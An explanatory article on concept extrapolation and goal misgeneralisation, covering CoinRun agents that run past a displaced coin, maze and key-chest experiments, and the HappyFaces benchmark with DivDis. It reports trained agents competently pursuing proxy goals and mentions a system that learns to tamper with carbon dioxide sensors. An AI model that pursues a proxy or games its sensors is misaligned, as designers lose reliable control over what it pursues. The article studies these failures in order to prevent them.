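# Concept extrapolation in reinforcement learning agents and how to evaluate it

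## What concept extrapolation is and why training data leave goals open

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept, feature or goal from the narrow setting where a system learned it to a wider one, while keeping its intended meaning. The term belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and is chiefly the work of Stuart Armstrong, who was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and later moved to the company Aligned AI. It addresses a general problem, which is that training data cover a limited range of situations in which some features always occur together, so a learner cannot tell from the data which of them mattered. When those features occur separately outside that range, the learner may follow the wrong one.

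Much of the experimental work uses simple video games, where an agent trained by reward can learn a goal that nobody intended.

### A coin that always lies at the wall

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns from a score by trial and error. At each moment the game is in some *state*, which includes the positions of the character, the monsters and the coin. The agent picks an action, such as jumping to the right. The game then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*, which is usually zero. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. Training gradually adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. In the experiments below, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the pixels of the screen as input.

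The running example is CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new layout of ground, obstacles and monsters for each *level*, with a single coin. The agent starts on the left and gets a reward only for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) changed the game so that in training the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The *training distribution* is the range of levels that can appear in training and how often each kind appears. A level with the coin halfway along never appears in training, so it is *out of distribution*.

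The reward can be described in two ways. Under "get the coin", the intended goal, the agent earns 1 when it first touches the coin and nothing otherwise. Under "go right", a proxy goal, it earns 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end. On the training levels these are the same event, which Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) write as $R = R'$ in *CoinRun*. Every reward the agent received in training therefore fits both descriptions.

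More training of the same kind does not help, and a line of probability theory makes it plain why. Let $D$ be the record of rewards. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R' \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid R')} \cdot \frac{P(R)}{P(R')}.$$

Both reward functions predict $D$ equally well, so the first fraction on the right equals 1. The learner therefore favours one goal over the other exactly as much after training as it did before, however many of these levels it sees. A neural network does not carry out this calculation, but no learner can use the rewards to tell the two goals apart when both goals predict the same rewards. Only a level with the coin somewhere else, or information from a source other than the rewards, can change the ratio.

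Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer someone's goal by watching them act. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. The ambiguity is harmful when the observed behaviour is optimal under two goals that would call for different actions in some unobserved situation, as with the coin at the wall. More than two goals can also fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that runs to the end of the level might be heading for a tall, left-facing wall, which becomes a distinct third goal if someone moves the wall or makes it permeable.

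### Why the easier goal tends to win

If the rewards cannot determine which goal the agent learns, its behavior when the coin moves depends on *inductive bias*, the set of tendencies that a network and its training method bring to any data. The most important one here is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the easiest feature that fits.

Image classifiers provide the simplest example of how training data leave goals open. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical classifier that learns to tell wolves from foxes using photographs of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. The easiest way to label every photograph correctly is to tell white from green, but a classifier that does this will mislabel a wolf on grass. The primer also describes a real medical system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays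 but was actually detecting chest drains. Because chest drains are a treatment for collapsed lungs, the system was best at identifying patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

Armstrong and colleagues state without qualification that an AI agent selects the simplest goal compatible with the data. Langosco and colleagues more cautiously expect proxies to be easier to learn for either of two reasons. A proxy may rest on features that the network learns more readily, or it may be denser, meaning that it provides a learning signal more often than the intended goal does. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for number of descendants and produced creatures who care about food and love. Both reasons plausibly apply to the coin, since moving right is useful in nearly every state of every level, whereas the coin is a small patch of pixels that matters only at the end.

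Simplicity bias is only a plausible explanation, though. Langosco and colleagues write that "go right" appears to be easier for the agent to learn, but the main evidence is that agents learn it. To a human player, the two goals are about equally simple. Simplicity bias therefore explains the outcome better than it predicts it, at least until someone measures how easy a goal is for a network to learn separately from whether the network learns it. The bias can also help, because it favours the intended goal when that goal is easier to learn.

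### From model splintering to value extrapolation

Armstrong calls the underlying event *model splintering*, a term he introduced in a 2020 post. A model here is any imperfect description of the world in terms of some set of features. It splinters when conditions change so much that concepts which used to apply no longer do. Filan's 2022 podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, covers a range of cases. A car in a new colour is a trivial case, because it is still a car. Changes in basic physics are at the other extreme. Energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but it clearly descends from the earlier one. Temperature has two successors: the quantity in physics, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the feeling of warmth that neuroscience studies.

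Armstrong also described to Filan a formalism in which a model consists of features and a probability distribution over the combinations of values they can take. The ideal gas laws, for instance, relate pressure, volume and temperature. Someone who moves to a model of bouncing atoms can translate the old features into the new ones and compare the two distributions. If they agree, the new model refines the old. If there are several kinds of atom and the gas laws hold only roughly, the comparison shows where the old description fails. Armstrong was unsure whether the formalism is useful for anything beyond clear thinking, and he expected experiments to settle most open questions.

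Franklin and colleagues' 2023 primer explains the idea less technically, using the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This definition worked well because a stopped heart was easy to check and went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. A police AI that learned this definition would today arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Surgery had separated these features, so people redefined death as brain death. If medicine ever learns to rebuild brains, they will have to redefine it again. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a bundle of correlated features like this, so any such concept can splinter when its features stop occurring together.

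Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where it breaks down, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a value, a reward function or a goal, this is called *value extrapolation*. Armstrong described value extrapolation to Filan as a subset of concept extrapolation, and he welcomed the narrower scope because an AI system need only extend the concepts on which human values depend. In the coin example, "the thing that earns reward" combined the coin and the right-hand end. Moving the coin separates the two, and value extrapolation would carry the goal over to the coin.

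The doctors who redefined death knew why death mattered, so they could ask which of the separated features made it matter. An agent with only a record of rewards has no such background, and the scheme does not account for this difference. Nor can anyone compute "as much of its meaning as possible". Armstrong granted in the interview that what counts as extrapolating *well* is itself a judgement that rests on human values. The coin game avoids this difficulty because its designers declare that the coin is the goal, and everyone can then check whether the agent gets it.

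### Goal misgeneralisation, defined

When an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training, the failure is *goal misgeneralisation*. Armstrong and colleagues give a compact definition. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ the set of test levels. $R$ is the intended reward function and $\pi$ the policy that the agent actually follows. For any reward function, a superscript marks a policy that collects as much of that reward as possible on average, so $\pi^{R}$ is an ideal coin-getter. The agent misgeneralises if there is some other reward function $R'$ for which

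$$\text{on } \mathcal{E}: \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \text{ and } \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R},$$

$$\text{on } \mathcal{E}': \quad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \text{ but } \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}.$$

On the training levels, the agent behaves like an ideal pursuer of the proxy, which is also how an ideal pursuer of the intended goal would behave. On the test levels, the agent still behaves like an ideal pursuer of the proxy, but an ideal pursuer of the intended goal would behave differently.

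If the coin is on a ledge halfway through the level, the ideal coin-getter climbs to the ledge, turning back if it has overshot. The ideal right-goer dodges the monsters and runs to the wall. An agent that runs to the wall meets both parts of the definition, and Langosco and colleagues saw their agents do roughly this.

The definition sets no threshold for $\approx$, so how much resemblance is enough is a matter of judgement. It also leaves the policy open, because several policies can maximise the same reward. An agent whose goal is to go right loses no reward by touching a coin in its path, so some test levels provide no evidence about the agent's goal, and an agent may collect many coins without pursuing them.

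Langosco and colleagues take another route. On their definition a policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward at test and its behaviour looks goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the path the agent takes. One is a weighted average over agents that each pursue some reward function,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R),$$

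where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the prior weight on each goal. The other, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages in the same way over "devices", policies that follow some fixed rule without optimising anything. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when the agent explanation gives the path the higher probability.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a small grid with a movable goal. They scored each account of a policy by the negative logarithm of its probability, where lower means a better explanation. A policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 under the agent account and 30 under the device account, which gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. A policy that had memorised one route, and moved at random when started from a different square, scored 72 under the agent account and 69 under the device account, which gave a probability of 0.07. So the test separates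 the two failures on a grid. Langosco and colleagues concede that in larger environments the sums quickly become intractable and a sensible prior over goals is hard to state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition is only semi-formal, since it doesn't fix what counts as low reward. Armstrong and colleagues need no such cut-off, but they rely instead on $\approx$, which is vague.

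### Two failures that resemble it

The memorised route is a loss of capability, as it would be if a CoinRun agent fell into the lava whenever the scenery looked unfamiliar. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sets two requirements for a policy, that it act capably in new situations and that it use its capabilities for the designer's goal. Goal misgeneralisation meets only the first, so it presupposes training that went fairly well. Skill that carries over to new situations needs varied training, because an agent that saw too few kinds of level tends to memorise sequences of moves and break down elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as more dangerous than a loss of capability, because an incapable agent causes accidents while a capable agent with the wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad states.

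Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward misspecification, in which the reward function itself is wrong. If the designer had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall, running past the coin would earn full marks. In the actual game the reward function is correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly. Langosco and colleagues use this difference in how the unwanted behaviour scores to distinguish the two problems.

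The distinction is clear in theory, but the agent cannot detect it during training. When the coin is always at the wall, a reward function that mistakenly rewards reaching the wall gives the same rewards as one that correctly rewards collecting the coin, so the same training run would produce the same agent. The two cases differ in where the mistake lies and how to fix it. A designer who rewarded reaching the wall can correct the reward function, but one who already rewards collecting the coin must either vary the training levels or find some way for the agent to extend its goal correctly. Franklin and colleagues count both kinds of failure as value splintering. One of their examples is a system rewarded for low carbon dioxide readings that learns to tamper with the sensors.

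### Producing candidate goals and choosing among them

To pursue "get the coin" in new levels, an agent needs to have that goal among the candidates it considers, and it needs a reason to prefer it. These are separate problems. Armstrong told Filan that people tend to focus on choosing between candidates, while he thought the larger challenge was having the right candidate at all. His example was an AI trained on videos of happy people. If the AI is already unsure whether its goal is "make videos of happy humans" or "make humans happy", most of the problem is solved, since a person can say which one is right. Ordinary training never reaches that point because it produces a single policy without a list of alternatives.

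Unlabelled data can help to produce the list. Armstrong's illustration uses images with one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower. A learner could use hundreds, because every curve of every digit separates the zeros from the ones. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one make the useful division clear, because they show that the upper and lower digits can differ while the strokes within each digit still match. Levels with a displaced coin do the same for CoinRun, even if the agent receives no reward in them. Before it has seen any, the agent has no more reason to separate the coin from the wall than to separate the left half of the coin from the right half.

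Such levels do not settle the choice, because both candidate goals still fit every recorded reward. A person can settle it by answering a question, although Armstrong called this a stopgap for current systems. Alternatively, the agent can be cautious and pursue both goals, for instance by maximising the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm gives each goal diminishing returns, so neglecting one entirely would probably lower the sum more than extra success at the other would raise it. In CoinRun, an agent can easily satisfy both goals by collecting the coin and then running to the wall.

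Filan raised a case where caution gives no guidance. Someone wants a high bank balance. That wish could extend to wanting a high balance always, or to wanting one only until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low balance afterwards. All the evidence to date fits both, but past that length they are exact opposites, so no compromise satisfies both. Armstrong answered that sudden reversals are complicated, that human values do not otherwise show them, and that people would reject them if asked. These are sensible grounds for rejecting the second candidate, but they are a prior about what people want, and the agent has to apply it while it is still listing candidates. Some of the choice is therefore made before a human can be consulted. In the coin game, the designers do much of this selection themselves when they decide that the coin and the wall are the two features to distinguish.

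## CoinRun: agents that run past the coin

Researchers built CoinRun to measure how far agents' skill carries over to new levels, and only later used it to test agents' goals. In 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent could score well by memorising them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game that generates unlimited levels, and kept the test levels separate from the training levels.

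The character dies if it touches a still or moving obstacle. A level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. After training on 100 levels, the better of the two main networks solved 99 per cent of those levels but only 67 per cent of new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, it solved 98 per cent of both the training levels and new ones.

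These scores measure skill but don't show which goal the agents learned, because the coin was at the right-hand end in the new levels too. An agent whose only goal was to run right could have earned the same scores. Cobbe and colleagues also built a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered over platforms, where running right is not enough. Agents learned that game too, though much more slowly and using a network with memory. So networks of this general kind can learn to look for coins when the reward depends on it.

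### Two proposals from 2019

In 2019 several people on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, wanted a clear demonstration of an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal. In his list of proposals, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger asked researchers to look for a model that pursues a proxy competently in new situations while doing badly on the true reward. "Inner alignment" is the question of whether a trained system's goal matches the one its training rewarded. Hubinger sketched a design in which an agent learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Matthew Barnett proposed a maze of keys and chests.

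Hubinger also worried that the demonstration could be trivial. If an experimenter makes two reward functions identical on the training data, it should not be very surprising when the agent learns the unintended one. He therefore hoped for an environment natural enough to contain many proxies that the experimenter had not planted.

Langosco and colleagues took up both ideas and added CoinRun, in work first released in 2021 and published in 2022. Hubinger's warning applies to their CoinRun experiment, since they fixed the coin to the wall on purpose. The original game also put the coin at the right-hand end, though, so the proxy existed before their experiment. The argument from identical rewards only establishes that an agent *could* learn either goal. It took an experiment to find out which goal the agent learns, and whether it still plays skillfully when the coin moves.

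### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade games. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. For testing, they moved the coin from the wall to a random place that the character can reach.

The agent is a neural network in which a shared stack of layers processes the screen image and feeds two smaller networks, the *actor* and the *critic*. The actor gives a probability for each possible action. The critic estimates how much more reward the agent will collect from the current state. The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the agent play for a while and then compares the rewards with the critic's estimates. Actions that led to more reward than the critic estimated become more likely. PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. The network had no memory of earlier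 screens. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

On training levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging monsters and jumping gaps. The same happened in several training runs with different random starting points. In their slides for a 2022 conference talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a plain loss of capability, which they produced by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

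Langosco and colleagues counted the two failures separately. An agent fails in capability if it dies or gets stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. It misgeneralises its goal if it reaches the end without the coin, so a death never counts as evidence of a wrong goal. They measured capability failures on levels from the training distribution and goal misgeneralisation on levels with randomly placed coins. However, the two rates do not add up to a total failure rate, because an agent that died while turning aside for an awkwardly placed coin would be counted in neither.

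Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent running to the wall collects a coin by accident. They treated the coin as invisible and counted how often the agent would have touched it anyway, which gave a baseline miss rate for a policy that ignores the coin. The agent trained only with coins at the wall missed somewhat less often than this baseline. It seems to have had a weak tendency to go for the coin, but its tendency to run right usually overrode it.

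### How many displaced coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. With random placement in just 2 per cent of levels, far fewer agents ran past the coin at test, and higher shares reduced the rate further. They plot these rates but don't give exact figures.

The size of this effect is surprising because such levels barely change the score. Let $q$ be the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and $b$ the chance that an agent running right touches such a coin by accident. If the agent never dies, its average reward per level is

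$$10\,\bigl[1 - q(1-b)\bigr].$$

At $q = 0.02$ this is at least 9.8 out of 10, so an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2 per cent of the reward. Cobbe and colleagues' best agents failed about 2 per cent of levels anyway. But the loss comes entirely from levels where the two goals require different actions, and no policy that ignores the coin can recover it. Two per cent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels, which is a good deal of evidence. Later work on minimax regret examines what happens when such levels are much rarer.

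Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a different training method and network. They varied how far the coin could be from the wall instead of how many levels had a displaced coin.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory of earlier screens | None | Recurrent layer of 256 units |
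| Training levels | 100,000 | About 100 million |
| What varied in training | Share of levels with a coin placed anywhere | Stretch of the level in which the coin could lie |
| Diversity that largely or wholly cured the failure | 2 per cent of levels | Rightmost 20 per cent of the level |

Shah and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs and tested each run on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agent still ran to the end in testing and usually ignored a coin in the middle. The accompanying video page, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows this agent dodging monsters, passing the coin and then earning nothing when time runs out. These clips are hand-picked, but the page also links to randomly selected ones.

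Langosco and colleagues' agent had no memory, so once it had overshot a coin and the coin had left the screen, its input would have contained no sign that it should turn back. The agent in Shah and colleagues' replication did have a memory and ran past coins too, which rules out lack of memory as an innocent explanation.

They also made the coin invisible, and the agent received almost the same rewards as with a visible coin. Langosco and colleagues had found a small difference between their agent and the baseline. The two set-ups differ in so many ways that the cause of this discrepancy is unclear, but both results imply that these agents collected most of their coins by accident.

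An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere. Shah and colleagues call this mild diversity, which is true of the distance between the coins and the end of the level, but not of how often the coins were displaced. They placed coins in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, so the rightmost 20 per cent apparently meant three positions, at 80, 90 and 100 per cent. The coin would then have been short of the end in about two levels out of three. Langosco and colleagues displaced few coins, but put them anywhere in the level. Neither experiment tried a few displaced coins that were all close to the end, which would be a harder test.

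The second result is also the better example of concept extrapolation. The rewards in that training run fitted both "get the coin" and "run to the last fifth of the level and look for a coin there", so they did not fully determine the goal. The agent extended its goal to the rest of the level as intended, without being rewarded for doing so. Simplicity bias plausibly helped, since a rule about coins is simpler than a rule about coins in one region.

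The experimenters knew in advance that they needed to vary the coin's position. Shah and colleagues say the main difficulty with using diverse training as a remedy is that designers have to foresee every relevant kind of variation before they deploy a system. They note that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers.

### Corners and colours

The companion tasks test whether the CoinRun result is specific to running right. In the first, which follows Hubinger's idea, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a randomly generated maze. During training the cheese is always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. A preference for one direction isn't enough to reach the corner, because the route is different in every maze and often leads away from the corner first. The agent had learned to navigate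 unfamiliar mazes, but to reach the corner rather than the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a remedy much like the one Shah and colleagues later used in CoinRun. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next, from size 1 to 16. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew. But somewhat to the researchers' surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer guaranteed finding the cheese.

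So variation near the usual location was enough in CoinRun, but for a long time it was not enough in the maze. This is possibly because the maze agent loses little by heading for the corner first, since the cheese is then only a few steps away, while a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin to the wall gets nothing unless it turns back. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differ in their training method and network. The 2 per cent figure from CoinRun therefore can't be used as a general estimate of how much diversity an agent needs.

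In both games so far, the agent's choice was between a position and an object. The second maze task tests colour against shape. In training, the agent gets its reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze. At test, the maze has a red diagonal line and a yellow gem instead. Leaving out trials where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, with 102 trials in all. It had learned to follow colour more than shape.

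Langosco and colleagues count this as misgeneralisation if the agent was supposed to collect lines. But nothing in the training reward favours shape over colour, and a person who had seen only the training mazes could reasonably pick either. The task therefore measures a bias in the network, which becomes a failure only once someone specifies that lines were the goal. The same is true of the coin, but the name of the game and its original rules make it easy to accept that the coin was the goal.

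### Keys and chests

Barnett's environment uses a different relation between proxy and goal. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, and if it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening chests earns reward. Keys are useful only for opening chests, and the environment tests whether the agent learns to pursue them for their own sake.

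With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the agent can open at most $\min(k, c)$ chests. In training there are twice as many chests as keys, so the maximum is $k$ and the agent needs every key to reach it. At test there are twice as many keys as chests, so the maximum is $c$ and the agent has no use for half of the keys.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, and that its reward was much lower than in training. Extra keys never add reward, and collecting them delays opening the chests. The training method discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per time step, so a chest opened 100 steps late counts for about 10 per cent less.

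Barnett had compared this to people's craving for calories, which has outlasted the scarcity of food. The analogy fits, but "the agent wants keys instead of chests" overstates the behaviour. The agent collected the keys first and still had chests to open afterwards. Barnett had proposed comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one playing optimally for keys and the other for chests. This would measure how far the agent had drifted from one goal towards the other, which the order of its actions does not.

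The task extends the CoinRun result. The other experiments depend on a proxy that the experimenters tied perfectly to the reward. Here the keys earned no reward by themselves, but the agent learned to pursue them because they had always been useful.

### What the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent was moving right or heading for the end wall, partly by making the wall permeable. An agent moving right has reason to continue past the wall, while one heading for the wall does not. The tests supported "move right" for the actor.

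The critic, by contrast, had learned a value estimate that depended strongly on the wall at the end, in both training and test levels, and only occasionally on the coin, the monsters and the buzzsaws. Langosco and colleagues found this using *attribution maps*, which estimate how strongly each pixel of the screen affects an output. They took the gradient of the value estimate with respect to every pixel, meaning the rate at which the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly.

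The critic's task of predicting future reward explains this well. On the training levels, a visible end wall signals that the ten-point reward is close. The coin also signals this, but the wall covers far more of the screen. An estimate based on the wall is therefore accurate throughout training and wrong only after the coin has moved.

The maps are weak evidence on their own. They show whether each pixel appears to raise or lower the estimate, but this direction is often hard to interpret. For example, a deadly buzzsaw sometimes seems to raise the estimate. Langosco and colleagues therefore relied on the size of the effect and ignored its direction. They conclude only that the wall appears to affect the critic's estimate more than the coin does, and they allow that the coin may have some effect too.

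Still, the result makes it harder to say what "the agent's goal" is. A single training run on one reward produced a network with an actor that behaves as though moving right were the goal and a critic that predicts reward when a wall is in view. Only the actor chooses actions at test time, so an observer sees only the actor's proxy. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent heads for the wall. That prediction looks correct on ordinary levels, where running right ends at the wall.

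### Is the runner goal-directed?

What Langosco and colleagues' comparison of "agent" and "device" explanations can establish depends on the details of how they ran it.

They set it up on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The agent explanation considers every accessible square as a possible goal, all equally likely in advance. For each goal $R$ it imagines a policy that usually moves towards the goal but takes a random step with probability $\varepsilon$. Since nobody knows how error-prone the policy is, it averages over all values:

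$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R) = \int_0^1 p_\varepsilon(\tau \mid R)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The device explanation treats errors in the same way but has no goals. A device detects only what kind of square lies directly ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each kind. With four possible moves, there are $4^4 = 256$ devices, compared with roughly 400 goals, so neither explanation gets a large advantage from having more options to fit to the behavior.

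The agent explanation easily accounts for a policy that walks to the square where the goal used to be, because that square is one of its 400 candidates. No device can reproduce the walk reliably, since nothing marks the square any longer, so the margin in that case is wide. The margin is narrow for the policy that had memorised one route because that policy mostly takes random steps, up to 50 of them. Fifty random choices among four moves have probability $4^{-50}$. The negative natural logarithm of that is about 69, which is the device explanation's score. The device explanation therefore accounted for the path no better than chance, and the agent explanation did slightly worse. The test classified this policy correctly, but a policy with some systematic habit and no goal would have been a harder case.

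A bigger limitation is that Langosco and colleagues generated all of these paths with simple programs rather than trained networks. They designed the misgeneralising paths to imitate what the mouse had done in the first maze. The exercise therefore confirms that the formula labels a path as goal-directed when they designed it to be, but it does not test the CoinRun agent or the mouse.

The verdict would also be least certain for CoinRun. "Press right, and jump when something is in the way" is a fixed response to what lies directly ahead, much like the rule of a device. An agent that mostly followed it would run past coins just as the trained agents did. Real CoinRun levels require more than that, because monsters move and jumps need timing, but it is hard to say how much more. The mouse is a stronger case, because a fixed response to the next square will not get it through an unfamiliar maze.

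Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents that goal. This definition does not use the comparison with devices. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the model to be *capable* of the intended goal in the test setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it perform the task well. In CoinRun, this could be checked by briefly training the agent that runs past coins on levels with displaced coins and measuring how quickly it learns to collect them. The experiments with more varied coin positions come close to this, but those agents met displaced coins during their original training, so the results do not show how much of the skill the right-running agent already had.

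## HappyFaces: learning two concepts from labels that fit both

In 2022 Aligned AI released HappyFaces, an image benchmark that presents the problem of the coin and the wall without a game or an agent. Each image is a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it. In every labelled image the word and the expression agree, so a classifier can fit all the labels by reading either one. The two concepts give different labels when the word and the expression conflict, as in a smiling face marked SAD.

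A standard network would probably call that image sad, since the word is more prominent than the expression. That label is correct if the designers wanted to extract text, but wrong if they wanted to recognise emotions. Aligned AI therefore wanted an algorithm that would produce both classifiers, so that a person could choose between them by labelling one conflicting image. The chosen classifier would then label every later conflicting image.

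### Data, targets and scores

The benchmark has three datasets:

- The labelled set contains only smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD.
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word, and the algorithm may not know which combination any image belongs to.
- The validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers and serves for scoring. Aligned AI also kept back a test set of similar composition.

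The algorithm trains on the first two sets and must output two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The unlabelled images correspond to unrewarded CoinRun levels with a displaced coin.

The *mix rate* is the share of images in a dataset whose face and word conflict. Aligned AI considers an algorithm more impressive the fewer conflicting images it needs, and ultimately wants a method that can detect an ambiguity from a single image. Its two targets are the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers label more than 90 per cent of test images correctly, and the average performance over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, scaled so that a perfect score is 1. Aligned AI compared its own unpublished algorithm, "extrapolate", with the published DivDis. The best results it reported were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and 0.903 on the average from 0 to 30 per cent.

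An algorithm can score 0.75 without separating the concepts. If both classifiers read only the word, the word classifier is right on all four combinations and scores 1. The expression classifier is right only on the two matching combinations and scores 0.5, so the average is 0.75. Two classifiers that label the matching images correctly and guess on the rest also average 0.75. Measured from this baseline, 0.925 is 70 per cent of the way to a perfect score and 0.903 is about 61 per cent. An average of 0.925 could also come from 0.99 on words and 0.86 on expressions, which would miss the first target as Aligned AI worded it.

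### How DivDis finds two classifiers

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, a *diversification method*, which trains several classifiers that all fit the labels but give different answers on other data. The classifiers share most of a neural network, and this shared part turns an image into a list of features. Each classifier also has its own *head*, a small output layer that turns the features into a probability for every label. Lee and colleagues mostly used two heads.

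Training minimises a sum of three terms, where $i$ and $j$ number the heads and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the second and third terms:

$$L = \sum_i C_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I_{ij} + \lambda_2 \sum_i G_i.$$

The first term sums the cross-entropy loss $C_i$ of each head on the labelled images. This loss is large when a head gives the correct label a low probability, so minimizing it makes every head fit the labels.

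The second term adds up $I_{ij}$, the *mutual information* between two heads on the unlabelled images, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images on which head $i$ answers $a$ and head $j$ answers $b$, then

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when the heads' answers are statistically independent. It is as high for two heads that always disagree as for two that always agree, so this penalty discourages both. Rewarding disagreement instead would favor heads that always give opposite answers, even though such heads rely on exactly the same feature.

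The third term sums the regularisers $G_i$, which compare how often a head gives each answer on the unlabelled images with how often the designer expects that answer, for instance based on its frequency among the labelled images. Without this term, a head could fit the labelled images and answer "happy" to every unlabelled one. A constant answer carries no information about the other head's answers, so the mutual information would be zero and the second head would be useless.

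After training, someone has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' outputs differ, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels. A person can also choose without new labels by looking at maps of the image regions each head relies on. For HappyFaces, one map would highlight the mouth and the other the lettering.

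Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures that each combine a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled pictures, a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, while the unlabelled pictures had no such correlation. Once a head was chosen, DivDis identified the vehicle in over 75 per cent of new pictures, and one extra label was enough to find the better head. Methods that train only one classifier did no better than guessing, which gives 50 per cent here because accuracy is measured on one chosen head, not averaged over two.

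DivDis was also tested on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds, altered so that bird and background always match in the labelled images. It scored 82.4 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, compared with 36.0 per cent for two independently trained networks with the same procedure for choosing between them. The extra labels therefore helped little unless training had already produced the right candidate, which fits Armstrong's view that producing candidates is the larger problem.

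### Why the mix rate matters

The mutual information penalty favours the right pair of heads only if the true features are independent in the unlabelled images. In a set of 100 unlabelled images, half the faces might smile and half the words might be HAPPY.

| Image | Number at a 50 per cent mix rate | Number at a 10 per cent mix rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | 25 | 45 |
| Not smiling, SAD | 25 | 45 |
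| Smiling, SAD | 25 | 5 |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | 25 | 5 |

Suppose one head reads expressions and the other reads words, both without error. At a 50 per cent mix rate, each pair of answers occurs on a quarter of the images, which is exactly $0.5 \times 0.5$. Every logarithm in the formula is zero, and so is the penalty. At 10 per cent the penalty is

$$2 \times 0.45 \ln \frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.37$$

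nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. The highest possible value for two balanced yes-or-no answers is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a perfect pair of heads pays more than half of the maximum penalty.

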